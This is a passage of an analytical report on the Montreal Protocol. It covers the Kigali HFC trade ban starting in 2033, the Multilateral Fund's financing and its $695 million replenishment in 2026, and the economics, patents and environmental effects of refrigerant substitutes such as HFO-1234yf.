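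Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, examined whether regional trade agreements led countries to ratify the Protocol's amendments sooner. If Article 4 blocks some of the trade an agreement is meant to free, the agreement is worth less to its members, so they have a reason to insist that their partners ratify. The researchers identified 44 trade agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting substances or the Protocol. The earliest, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

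They then estimated how the number of agreements a country had signed affected its chance of ratifying each of the four pre-Kigali amendments in a given year, if it had not already done so. Their two methods gave very different results for the ozone clauses.

| Amendment | Effect of each ozone clause, comparing similar countries | Effect of each ozone clause, with country and year effects |
|---|---|---|
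| London, 1990 | +30%, not significant | +22% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | +34%, not significant | +180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | +10%, not significant | +112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | +16%, not significant | +77% |

The estimates in the left-hand column allow for differences in income, region and developing-country status. Those in the right-hand column, which the researchers prefer, compare each country with itself over time and also allow for changes that affect all countries in a given year. All four estimates in the right-hand column are statistically significant.

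There is reason to be cautious about the larger figures. A country drops out of the data once it ratifies an amendment, so its ratification always falls in its last year there, when its total of trade agreements is also usually highest. Comparing a country with itself over time can therefore show a link between the two even if neither caused the other, and adjusting for common yearly changes only partly removes the problem. The evidence for trade agreements in general is firmer, because each additional agreement went with faster ratification under both methods. However, governments keen to sign trade agreements may also be quicker to ratify environmental ones.

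Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether trade agreements changed what countries did after joining. They compared countries' consumption of ozone-depleting substances in the three years before and after they signed 265 agreements. Relative to the Protocol's targets, CFC consumption fell after countries signed an agreement with an ozone clause and rose after they signed one without, though in the second case it stayed within the targets on average. The CFC result did not clearly depend on whether a country could enforce the clause through the trade agreement's own dispute procedure. The clauses may therefore have worked without any real threat of punishment, or they may have been more common in agreements with partners that also supplied cleaner technology. The United States, the EU or Canada belonged to 25 of the 44 agreements.

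All the agreements in the study predate Kigali, and the HFC results show that such clauses can have a narrow effect. When the Protocol tightened a country's HCFC limit by 1 per cent, the country's HFC emissions rose by about 0.2 per cent, and by more after it had signed a trade agreement. The researchers found no clear sign that ozone clauses weakened this shift from HCFCs to HFCs.

### The case against giving the ban much credit

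Sceptics of the ban's importance can point to other reasons for the Protocol's success. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, an article on cooperation in very large groups, lists the tangible danger of skin cancer, strong scientific agreement, available substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries. Some influential states had reason to act even if no others did, unlike the states in the invented case, which all lose by cutting alone. The article still gives the trade rules a supporting role because they kept companies from moving to non-member countries while continuing to sell to members.

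The slow pace of ratification also suggests that the loss of trade was not a serious threat to most governments, since they should otherwise have moved faster. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that developing countries took an average of 6.9 years to ratify the original Protocol and 7.8 years to ratify the London Amendment. Developed countries took about four and a half years for each. The last ratification of the London Amendment came in 2012, nearly two decades after members had to stop trading the gases it controls with outsiders. The ban could still have mattered to countries with large export industries, because the averages give every country equal weight and so are little guide to the states whose trade was at stake.

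In a book on the trade rules, Brack (1996) concluded that they had helped significantly to attract signatories and limit ozone depletion. This is compatible with much of the sceptics' case. Visible harm and affordable substitutes could have brought in the first large group of states, and the ban could then have made it costly for the rest to stay out. In Barrett's model, too, the ban can't get an agreement started unless something else brings in enough states.

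### Kigali's ban starts in 2033

The rest of the Kigali Amendment has applied since 2019, but under the text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the changes to Article 4 take effect on 1 January 2033, provided that at least seventy states have ratified. The EU's own ratification does not count towards the seventy. Montenegro became the seventieth state on 23 April 2019, according to the dates in the UN's registered copy of the text, so the ban will start on time unless the parties change the treaty again. Until 2033, the Protocol allows members to trade HFCs with outsiders, but they must license the trade.

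Kigali's ban will also be narrower than the one on CFCs. It covers HFCs themselves but does not provide for a list of products that contain them. After 2033, a country outside the agreement that makes its own HFCs could still fill air conditioners with them and sell these to members, unless the importing country's own law forbids it. The HFCs in those appliances would not count towards the importer's limit. The old problem of production shifting to non-members could therefore return with finished goods, though only if a country with a sizeable appliance industry stayed out.

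A weaker and later penalty has less influence on a government's decision. In the invented case, halving the cost of lost trade from 20 to 10 raises the threshold from 73 other members to 96. The delay alone could halve the cost, because a government that discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year would in 2019 have given a loss in 2033 only about half the weight of an immediate one.

The ban may still have influenced governments that were planning ahead. A chemical plant built in 2020 should still be running when the ban starts in 2033, and its owner would not want to lose export customers halfway through the plant's life. Countries that import all their HFCs also had reason to worry about future supply. But these concerns don't explain why 65 parties had ratified before 2019. The amendment takes effect for a new member ninety days after it deposits its ratification, so a government concerned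 only about the ban could wait until the start of October 2032 without losing any trade.

Governments' familiarity with the Montreal Protocol explains the early ratifications of the Kigali Amendment better than the trade ban does. By 2016 every state had ratified the Protocol and its four earlier amendments, and each had officials who licensed imports and reported data. For many governments, ratifying a fifth amendment to a familiar treaty was a smaller step than joining a new one. This explanation is difficult to test because there are no states without that experience to compare with. If the earlier trade bans under Article 4 helped persuade states to join the Protocol, they also contributed indirectly to Kigali by building the membership that later adopted it.

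The ban's start date may also have made little difference to most governments. Almost nine in ten parties to the Protocol had joined the Kigali Amendment after ten years, so it does not appear to have spread more slowly than the London Amendment, whose ban began within a few years of its adoption. The comparison is rough, because governments had far more experience with the Protocol by 2016 than in 1990, and developing countries could count on its fund from the start. But if an early ban had been decisive, Kigali should have spread much more slowly than London.

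The states that have not yet ratified will provide a better test of whether the threat of losing trade still matters. Under the threshold model, they are in the weakest possible position, because they would lose HFC trade with almost the entire world while members would lose very little. A rush of ratifications in 2031 and 2032 would suggest that the threat does matter. If these states ratify at the usual pace, or stay out past the deadline, the evidence will favour the sceptics' view in the case of HFCs.

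## How the Multilateral Fund pays for compliance

The Multilateral Fund makes it cheaper for governments to join the Montreal Protocol, adding to the economic pressure the trade ban puts on those that stay outside. Developed countries pay into the Fund, which covers developing countries' agreed incremental costs, or the extra costs of meeting the treaty's limits. By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

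### Why the parties created the Fund in 1990

The 1987 Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits but set aside no money to help them. China and India, which used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators, did not join. Their governments argued that richer countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer and should pay to repair it. They asked for a dedicated fund on top of existing aid, and for access to CFC substitutes, which a few Western companies controlled.

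The parties created the Fund at their London meeting in 1990. They planned a budget of $160 million for the first three years, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. China and India got less of what they wanted on technology. The amended treaty asks members to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes on fair terms, but it can't force a company to license a patent. The Fund can pay patent and royalty fees instead.

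The London text also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the financing and technology they receive. If a country can't meet a limit because this support is inadequate, it can notify the Secretariat. The other parties must then meet to decide what to do, and until they have met, they can't start non-compliance proceedings against the country over that limit. The Kigali Amendment extended these provisions to HFCs.

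The United States at first opposed a new fund because it feared setting a precedent for much larger payments on climate change. It dropped its opposition shortly before the London meeting, and the parties wrote into the treaty that the arrangement did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues.

It is hard to say how much the Fund helped bring in China and India, because the trade ban was taking effect at the same time. But the parties had made a third of the first budget conditional on the two countries' membership, so they clearly expected money to help persuade them.

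### Who pays and who decides

The parties divide the cost among developed countries according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income. No country pays more than 22 per cent of the total, and the United States, the largest contributor, is at that cap. Governments can pay in cash, in promissory notes or by running projects themselves.

An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money. It normally works by consensus, but a vote would require a two-thirds majority that included a majority of each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore set conditions or approve grants alone. At the World Bank, by contrast, a country's votes depend largely on its financial stake.

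Four agencies run most of the projects: the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. A government and its chosen agency draw up a plan, the Fund's secretariat in Montreal checks the costs, and the committee approves a multi-year agreement with annual limits on the country's consumption. The Fund then pays in instalments. For HCFC plans, the committee asked agencies to leave 10 per cent of the money for servicing equipment until the last year, so a country that stops early would lose that money.

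### From a factory's costs to a grant

The parties have agreed on a list of costs that the Fund may cover, including new factory equipment, patents and designs, training, and the early retirement of machinery. The Fund also supports repair shops and other refrigerant users, for example by paying to train technicians to recover the gas instead of venting it.

Walton, an appliance maker in Bangladesh, used a grant from the Fund to switch its refrigerators from HFC-134a to isobutane, a flammable gas with almost no warming effect. The invented figures below show how the rules would work for a smaller factory that uses 100 tonnes of HFC-134a a year and is 15 per cent foreign-owned.

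| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of converting the factory to isobutane | $1,500,000 |
| Less machines the owner was about to replace anyway | −$200,000 |
| Less savings from cheaper refrigerant | −$100,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,200,000 |
| Less the foreign owners' 15 per cent share | −$180,000 |
| Eligible cost | $1,020,000 |
| Grant, if the ceiling is $9 per kilogram of HFC | $900,000 |

The Multilateral Fund pays a company's compliance costs up to a ceiling, called a cost-effectiveness threshold, and the company pays the rest. The ceiling differs between industries, and in some it is higher for small and medium-sized firms.

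At the treaty's GWP of 1,430, the 100 tonnes of HFC-134a the factory used each year equal 143,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The grant therefore costs $6.29 per tonne of CO2-equivalent if only the first year counts, $1.26 if the factory would otherwise have used HFC-134a for five years, and 63 cents if it would have done so for ten. Nobody can observe what the owner would have done without the grant, so any cost per tonne rests partly on a guess.

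Paying by the kilogram works badly for countries that use very little gas. An island state with no appliance factories still needs import licences, trained customs officers and a way to certify technicians. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, at the July 2026 talks, Cuba argued that these fixed costs weigh more heavily on small users. TEAP confirmed that its estimates for these countries mainly covered fixed costs and training, with little room for anything else. The training figure did not include certification, licensing or suitable equipment. Cuba wanted the parties to send TEAP's findings on small countries to the Executive Committee for its 2028 review of the cost rules. The EU, Canada and the United States objected, and the item closed without a decision.

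### What the Fund has paid for under Kigali

The Fund first paid for "enabling" projects in 141 countries, which helped governments prepare to ratify the amendment, license HFC imports and report their data. It then began funding Kigali HFC implementation plans, the national programmes for meeting the limits. By October 2026 the Executive Committee had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment*. That is an average of $1.9 million per country. At least 34 developing countries that had ratified the amendment did not yet have an approved plan.

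UNEP's deputy head, Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, told the Kigali meeting that these investments were helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, allAfrica reported. Dividing the investments by that tonnage gives about $2.20 a tonne, a small fraction of the price of an EU carbon permit. This is only a rough guide, because it excludes what governments and companies spent themselves, and the report of her speech gives no period for the 78 million tonnes. Much of the saving is probably still a forecast. TEAP considered the plans too new to be a useful record of what conversions cost.

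The Fund also has separate money for energy efficiency in factories and equipment servicing, and has set up a revolving fund for the same purpose. These payments go beyond what countries need to comply, but they are practical because a factory already rebuilding its production line for a new refrigerant can improve the compressor at the same time. In 127 countries, the Fund is paying for inventories of used and unwanted gas and for plans to collect and dispose of it. The treaty's limits on production and consumption do not cover gas already inside old machines.

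The total for the amendment's first decade was $295.6 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*. If the Secretariat's figure for the 91 plans counts costs in the same way, about $121 million went to everything else.

### How the parties arrived at $695 million

Every three years the parties set the Fund's budget, a process they call replenishment. Each budget combines new money with money left over from earlier periods. The table gives selected budgets in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

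| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The $965 million for 2024–2026 was a record partly because it included money carried over from earlier years. Probably more than half of that money came from the $246 million that the parties had set aside from 2018–2020 for use after 2023. New contributions rose by only about a tenth.

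TEAP initially estimated that the Fund would need $1.28–1.76 billion for 2027–2029. This included $451–573 million to finish phasing out HCFCs, $702 million to $1.05 billion for HFCs, and $129 million for national ozone offices and the Fund's own running costs. The HFC estimate alone was two to four times what the Fund had put into the Kigali Amendment in ten years.

Much of the range came from the timing of payments for HFC plans. TEAP proposed a faster and a slower schedule, and the faster one needed $268 million more in 2027–2029. Over the nine years to 2035, the two schedules cost almost exactly the same, about $2.3–2.5 billion.

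Donors had a stronger objection to the way TEAP measured the cuts. The parties had told TEAP to base its estimate on compliance with the treaty, so it measured each country's cut from its baseline, even if the country was already using less. For example, a developing country with a baseline of 15.2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent might use only 10 million tonnes a year. It could meet its 2029 limit, which is 10 per cent below the baseline, without cutting anything, but TEAP's method would still put a price on a cut of 1.52 million tonnes. TEAP also priced the part of the baseline that comes from HCFCs, treating it as gas used to service equipment. A generous baseline, which gives a country room to grow, therefore also raises the estimate of what it needs from the Fund.

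In July 2026 the United States, Canada, Japan and the EU asked TEAP to use actual consumption instead. The United States, the sharpest critic, called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist" and, with Australia, argued that the last replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the new budget to match the needs TEAP had identified. Several parties opposed using the latest consumption figures.

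There is a good argument for TEAP's method, because a country whose market for air conditioners is growing may be well below its limit today and above it in 2035. If the Fund waits until then, the country will have more HFC equipment to maintain and more factories to convert. But the method produces a funding estimate that countries are unlikely to need in full within three years. TEAP had assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the amendment in April would ratify by 2029, and acknowledged to Japan that this was optimistic.

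The parties agreed that TEAP should rely more on past costs and on average funding over the previous six years. The revised estimate, reported by allAfrica, was $1.23–1.69 billion, only about 4 per cent lower, and the two sides still disagreed. Even EIA, a campaign group that wants faster HFC cuts, recommended a budget similar to the previous $965 million, much less than TEAP's lowest figure, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press.

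The parties settled on $695 million in the early hours of 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat described the package as adequate and presented it partly as a way to use unspent funds efficiently. But many delegates complained that the amount did not reflect the needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

The budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of TEAP's revised estimate, but it looks less severe next to past spending. The donors were right that the Fund had more money than it could spend. If the $335 million carried over is all that remained from 2024–2026, the Fund used or committed about $630 million of its $965 million in those years, and the new budget is about 10 per cent larger than that.

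The drop in new money is more serious. At $360 million, contributions are almost a third lower than in the previous period and the smallest since the Fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation. A donor with a 22 per cent share would contribute about $79 million over three years, down from $116 million. The leftover money can fill the gap only once, so if the Fund spends the whole $695 million by 2029, donors would have to nearly double their contributions to keep the next budget at the same level. TEAP expects the Fund to need $1.1–1.3 billion in 2030–2032.

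### What the smaller budget means for the 2029 cut

Most developing countries must limit their HFC consumption to 90 per cent of their baseline from 1 January 2029. The smaller budget is unlikely to put that cut at risk overall. China, by far the largest producer and consumer among them, was already below the 2029 level in 2023. TEAP found that HFC production in both China and India was well below their first limits, and expected that before 2030 both would need money only to prepare their plans, not to convert HFC plants.

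The shortage is more likely to affect countries whose HFC use is close to their limit and those without an approved plan. The Fund must also pay for the end of the HCFC phase-out, which developing countries must largely complete by 1 January 2030. If it paid TEAP's original low estimates for HCFCs and running costs in full, it would have only $115 million left for HFCs over three years. That figure is probably too low, since the HCFC estimate may also be too high. But the Executive Committee will have reason to put off second-stage HFC plans, which prepare countries for the 30 per cent cut in 2035. Factories need years to convert, so the effects of the 2026 decision may not appear until well after the 2029 deadline.

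### Whether the Fund overpays

Critics can object that the Fund rewards pollution. A factory that uses more HFC can claim a larger grant, while one whose owner paid to switch early generally gets nothing. Some companies may be paid twice, because the parties agreed when they adopted the Kigali Amendment that factories which had already converted from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs could get support to convert again, even if the Fund had paid for the first conversion. The Fund also pays chemical companies to reduce their HFC-23 emissions.

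The parties limited the incentive to build HFC factories in order to be paid for converting them. Capacity installed after 1 January 2020 does not qualify for funding in most developing countries, and the cut-off is 1 January 2024 in India and the other nine countries with later deadlines. But the parties announced these dates more than three years in advance, which left time to build factories that would qualify.

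The rule on second conversions is defensible because many of these factories chose HFCs on the advice of the Protocol's own experts and agencies, and their owners could fairly object to paying when that advice changed. Without the rule, companies would also have had good reason to resist the next switch until they knew whether it was the last.

The Fund is most likely to overpay where the market is already adopting an alternative, as it was with R-32. A grant for a change that a company was about to make achieves very little. The deductions and ceilings limit these losses, but staff can't use them to identify which companies would have acted without a grant. The large carry-over shows that donors had supplied money faster than countries could turn it into approved projects, not that individual grants were too generous.

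The main defence of the Fund is that governments accept binding limits more readily when they know someone will pay for them. Its defenders consider some waste acceptable if nearly every developing country is in the treaty. The events of 1990 support this view, because China and India asked for a fund and joined once they had one. The 2016 agreement also supports it, because donors and philanthropists offered extra money for early action. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, made the same case in Kigali in November 2026, calling an adequate and predictable replenishment the foundation of her country's plans. Kenya's public broadcaster KBC reported that a group of civil society organisations also asked for predictable funding there.

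Steady funding probably matters more for this purpose than large sums. Before 2026, new contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million in every three-year period since 1994, so a government planning a ten-year phase-out could reasonably expect the next instalment. The cut to $360 million weakens that expectation. The effect should show if the parties try to speed up the HFC timetable, because developing countries would then have to decide whether to accept tighter limits before knowing how much donors will pay.

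## The substitutes and the companies that sell them

The cost of converting a factory, and whether its owner needs a grant, depends on which gas replaces the HFC. Propane and ammonia are cheap chemicals that many companies can make. The newer fluorinated gases cost far more, and two American companies, DuPont and Honeywell, held most of the key patents on them when governments negotiated the Kigali Amendment. Although both companies also made HFCs, they stood to gain from a limit on them. DuPont spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours in 2015, and Honeywell spun off its own as Solstice in 2025.

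### Why no single gas replaces HFCs

The table compares the main substitutes and gives the pressure at which each condenses at 40°C. For comparison, HFC-134a condenses at about 10 bar and R-410A at about 24 bar.

| Refrigerant | GWP | Safety | Pressure at 40°C | Efficiency in heat | Typical use | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFO-1234yf | Under 1 | Mildly flammable | 10 bar | Close to HFC-134a | Cars | Most patents on its use have lapsed; some on making it last into the 2030s |
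| R-454B (HFC-32 and HFO-1234yf) | 466 | Mildly flammable | 23 bar | Close to R-410A | Ducted air conditioners, heat pumps | Chemours has patents on the blend |
| R-449A (HFCs and HFO-1234yf) | About 1,400 | Non-flammable | 18 bar | Close to older HFC blends | Shop refrigeration | Chemours has patents on the blend |
| R-32 | 675 | Mildly flammable | 25 bar | Good, but compressors run hot | Room air conditioners | None on the gas; some on equipment |
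| Propane | About 3 | Highly flammable | 14 bar | Good | Small air conditioners, shop freezers | None on the gas |
| Isobutane | About 3 | Highly flammable | 5 bar | Good | Household refrigerators | None on the gas |
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | Non-flammable; can suffocate | Does not condense; runs at about 100 bar | Poor without extra components | Supermarkets, water heating | None on the gas |
| Ammonia | 0 | Toxic, mildly flammable | 16 bar | High | Cold stores, food factories | None on the gas |

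Low warming and low flammability are hard to combine in one refrigerant. HFO molecules have a carbon-carbon double bond that reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere attack within days or weeks, so the gas has little time to trap heat. But a molecule that reacts easily in air also tends to burn more easily. Adding stable HFCs, as in R-449A, makes the blend less flammable but raises its GWP.

Pressure also limits the choice of refrigerant. Isobutane is thin at working pressures, so a compressor must pump a large volume of it to move much heat. That suits a refrigerator but would make an air conditioner bulky. Carbon dioxide needs much stronger pipes, and above 31°C it no longer condenses, which wastes energy on hot days. The Ozone Secretariat reports better results in warm climates from systems with additional compressors and with ejectors, which recover some of the energy lost when the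 gas expands. These systems cost more and need technicians who can service them.

HFCs are harder to replace in some uses. Refrigerated trucks shake, travel through different climates and may break down far from a trained technician. Most large ones still use HFCs or blends containing them. Makers of asthma inhalers must show regulators that a new propellant is safe to breathe. Inhalers produced about 11 per cent of the UK's fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions in 2022, up from about 8 per cent a decade earlier, partly because other industries were switching faster.

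### Safety codes and flammable gases

Propane would be a strong candidate for most air conditioners if it were not flammable. If a small unit leaked 300 grams into a closed room of 20 square metres, the air would contain about 6 grams of propane per cubic metre, roughly a sixth of the minimum concentration that can ignite. A larger system that leaked 2 kilograms into the same room would exceed that minimum. Propane is also heavier than air and can collect near the floor, so even the small leak carries some risk. Safety codes therefore limit how much propane a unit may contain.

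Supporters of propane object that old codes protect the market for fluorinated gases by keeping out a cheap, unpatented one. In 2022 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes international safety standards, raised its limit for propane in air conditioners to just under a kilogram for units with extra safeguards. But countries still have to adopt the standard, and local building codes may be stricter.

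The case for caution is strongest where installers have little training. The Ozone Secretariat expects many countries that make no cooling equipment to import units with flammable refrigerants before they have enough people to install and repair them safely. Propane air conditioning in these countries is still at the pilot stage. A German-run project replaced just over 350 units with propane models in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali and Senegal between 2021 and 2025.

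### How a limit on HFCs creates a market for HFOs

HFO-1234yf does the same job in a car as the older HFC-134a, but in Europe in 2016 it cost about $75 a kilogram, at least five times as much. Bhushan (2016) reported this estimate, which came from informal talks with industry, in *Resolving the IPR Issue during HFC Phase-down*, written for the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in New Delhi. Few carmakers would pay an extra $60 a kilogram unless a rule required them to switch.

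A national limit changes the comparison because an importer must use part of a scarce allowance for each kilogram of HFC. One kilogram of HFC-134a uses 1.43 tonnes of CO2-equivalent from the allowance, while HFO-1234yf uses none. At Bhushan's prices, HFO-1234yf becomes cheaper once the allowance is worth more than about $42 a tonne.

The limit also steered demand away from common HFCs, on which the American companies had lost their advantage. The basic patents had expired, and Chinese factories could make the gases cheaply. By 2023 China accounted for 85 per cent of world HFC production by CO2-equivalent (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024*).

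American industry made this argument openly. JMS Consulting and Inforum's *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018) predicted that the amendment would keep cheap foreign HFCs out of the US market and help American companies use their HFO patents to expand. It projected US exports of pure HFOs in 2027 at $850 million with ratification and $300 million without. JMS, a consultancy, and Inforum, an economic modelling group at the University of Maryland, prepared the study for two trade associations, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI) and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy.

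Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, named the two companies' HFOs as one of the main reasons the United States had pushed for an HFC agreement from 2008. The companies' clear interest helps explain why American industry supported the amendment. It explains the amendment itself less fully, because small island states with no chemical industry also campaigned for limits.

### Which came first, the substitute or the rule

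DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified possible substitutes in the 1970s, including HFC-134a, but cut back the research around 1980. The new gases would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no rule obliged customers to buy them. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and it supported international limits. It did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol.

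DuPont therefore had no finished product when it changed its position. It also expected American rules of some kind, and an international agreement would bind its foreign competitors too. The prospect of regulation led the company to resume its shelved research.

Honeywell applied for patents on HFO-1234yf before the EU limited which refrigerants could be used in car air conditioning. Its earliest American applications date from October 2002, according to Taddonio, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Status of Patents and Legal Challenges*, a review for IGSD. The European Commission proposed the limits in 2003, and the EU adopted them in 2006. The directive required a GWP below 150, first in new models and from 2017 in all new cars, which ruled out HFC-134a. Honeywell may have expected the rule, because governments had been discussing HFC emissions since the 1990s.

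Honeywell and DuPont then worked together to bring HFO-1234yf to market. The trade news site Cooling Post described it as the only viable option for meeting the European rule. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, disagreed. It reported in 2012 that the gas had caught fire in its crash tests, and later fitted carbon dioxide systems in some models. Most carmakers still chose the HFO. Before the Kigali meeting, Honeywell said that more than 8 million cars were using the gas and that it expected 18 million by the end of 2016, according to Autocar Professional's *Honeywell inks pact with Navin Fluorine to increase supply*.

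One substitute was already in millions of cars before the Kigali Amendment, so the amendment can't have caused its invention. Other substitutes were on sale too, including isobutane, which was used in refrigerators that had reached European shops in the early 1990s. In 2015, AHRI's members committed $5 billion to developing equipment for new refrigerants. Where substitutes were less ready, the negotiators wrote looser terms, such as the later dates for hot countries. This evidence supports the claim that substitutes made the amendment possible.

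But companies did not adopt a substitute just because one existed. Taddonio and colleagues found that by 2021 HFO-1234yf had become the main refrigerant in new cars in North America, Europe and Japan, while the vast majority of cars made in China still used HFC-134a. According to Bhushan, many Chinese and Indian manufacturers were already fitting HFO systems to cars for export to Europe and the United States in 2016. They used the technology where the customer's government required or rewarded it. Price and patents also held back the switch in China.

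The European rule created a large market for HFO-1234yf, and that market made a worldwide limit easier to accept ten years later. Kigali's strongest effect on technology is likely to be spreading existing substitutes to countries that had no such rules.

### The forecast of 33,000 American jobs

The JMS and Inforum study became best known for estimating that ratification would create 33,000 additional manufacturing jobs in the United States by 2027. The figure was 150,000 when suppliers and workers' spending were included. The trade associations sent the study to the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department, according to Cooling Post's *US expects $12.5bn Kigali trade boost*.

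The jobs follow almost directly from what the researchers assumed about trade in cooling equipment.

| Forecast for 2027 | Without US ratification | With US ratification |
|---|---|---|
| US demand for equipment | $76.2 billion | $76.2 billion |
| Imports as a share of that demand | 45.2% | 36.7% |
| US share of world equipment exports | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Direct manufacturing jobs | 195,000 | 228,000 |

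The researchers based the trade shares on interviews and a questionnaire answered by industry economists, so companies that wanted ratification supplied the main assumption behind the benefit of ratifying. They argued that American companies had gained from earlier switches of refrigerant, but by their own figures imports grew from 12 per cent of US demand in 1997 to 35.5 per cent in 2016, although the United States belonged to the Protocol throughout.

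The model assumes the same US demand in both forecasts, so it leaves out any sales lost if new equipment costs more. According to the study, any cost increase would probably be small for most products. JMS and Inforum examined this question separately in *Consumer Cost Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018), which came out seven months after the jobs forecast, too late to affect it. The model also counts every new job in the industry as a gain, although many of those workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

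The original study attributed all 33,000 jobs to ratification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and other business groups later told senators that half of them depended on it, probably because a 2020 law had already begun a domestic phase-down. In the Congressional Record (2022), a senator credited the phase-down itself with all 33,000, citing a "University of Maryland study".

Estimates from bodies that do not sell refrigerants measure net benefits or funding needs, not jobs or exports. In 2021 the EPA put the net benefit of the domestic phase-down at $272.7 billion for 2022–2050, nearly all of it from avoided climate damage. TEAP's estimate of $2.3–2.5 billion for developing countries' HFC plans to 2035 covers only the costs that the Multilateral Fund will pay. These figures suggest that the switch is affordable, but they do not support the forecast of an export boom. The forecast of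 33,000 jobs is best read as the output of an economic model based on the industry's hopes for its market share.

### Patents and prices as seen from India

To Indian companies, the same patents looked like a charge for obeying the treaty. Bhushan and India's patent research institute found 107 Indian patent filings related to HFO-1234yf and its blends. Twenty covered ways of making the gas, 11 equipment, and 76 blends and their uses.

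The use patents worried Bhushan most. A company can sometimes get round a patent on a manufacturing process by inventing another process. But Honeywell's Indian patent of 2012 covered cooling a car with mixtures containing 5 to 99 per cent HFO-1234yf, so an Indian chemist who found a new way to make the gas would still need a licence to sell it to an Indian carmaker for that use. Bhushan called the combination of patents "ring-fencing". He expected chemical companies in developing countries to become contract manufacturers, as Navin Fluorine had done by agreeing to make the gas in India and sell it only to Honeywell.

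Only eight of the 107 filings had led to granted patents by 2016. But one broad patent can block a market, and Bhushan doubted that Indian companies would spend years challenging it in court.

His cost estimates are weaker. He put the cost to India at $1 billion a year by assuming 5 million cars and an extra $200 for each. But $200 was the low end of his estimate for a whole new air-conditioning system, and a car with HFC-134a needs a system too. A car holds roughly half a kilogram of refrigerant, so at a price difference of $60 a kilogram the gas would add about $30 a car, or $150 million a year, plus the cost of some changes to the equipment.

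Bhushan also expected carmakers in developing countries to switch quickly, before the patents expired, and so rejected advice to wait. Most carmakers in China did wait. The American think tank C2ES (2016) identified the nine most important patents on using the gas in cars in the United States, Europe and Japan, all belonging to Honeywell. By August 2021, legal challenges had defeated seven of the eight European patents that Taddonio and colleagues examined. The eighth was due to expire in 2024, along with the last of the American patents. In China, Cooling Post reported, a court upheld Honeywell's claims against the French producer Arkema, but seven of the nine Chinese patents in Taddonio and colleagues' review were due to expire by the end of 2026.

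The dispute has since moved to patents on making HFO-1234yf. In March 2026 Chemours announced that the European Patent Office's appeal boards had upheld one of its process patents, according to Refindustry's *European Patent Office upholds Chemours HFO-1234yf process patent* (2026). The company says its patents run into the mid-2030s. In a statement carried by Climate Control News, it defended them as protection for its and Solstice's long-term investment in bringing the gas to market.

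That defence is partly right, since developing and testing a refrigerant costs much more than copying one. But a process patent restricts competitors less than a broad patent on use. The Indian producer SRF announced a pilot plant to make HFO-1234yf with its own technology, according to Cooling Post's *Second Indian firm to pilot R1234yf*, and China made about 11,000 tonnes of the gas in 2024. India's objection was therefore well founded in 2016 but is much weaker now, at least for cars. Developing countries that delayed the switch avoided the highest prices but emitted HFC-134a for more years.

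### TFA and the PFAS dispute

The reaction that gives HFO-1234yf its low GWP also produces trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries it into soil and water, where no known natural process breaks it down at a meaningful rate. Nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf becomes a molecule of TFA, and because the two weigh almost the same, a tonne of leaked gas produces about a tonne of acid. HFC-134a also forms TFA, but much less. Bhushan's brief gives a fivefold difference, while a modelling study cited by Bai and colleagues found that replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf would raise the global TFA burden 33-fold.

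Bai and colleagues estimate that refrigerants and related gases from China had produced more than 200,000 tonnes of TFA by 2024. Most of this must have come from older gases, because forming that much from HFO-1234yf would take about eighteen years of production at China's 2024 rate. The main worry about HFOs is what would happen if they replaced HFCs on a large scale.

Producers answer that the amounts are too small to matter. Honeywell (2024) called the effect of HFOs breaking down to TFA "de minimis". Producers also argue that concentrations in lakes and rivers will stay thousands of times below harmful levels, and that car air conditioners are sealed systems from which scrapyards must recover the gas.

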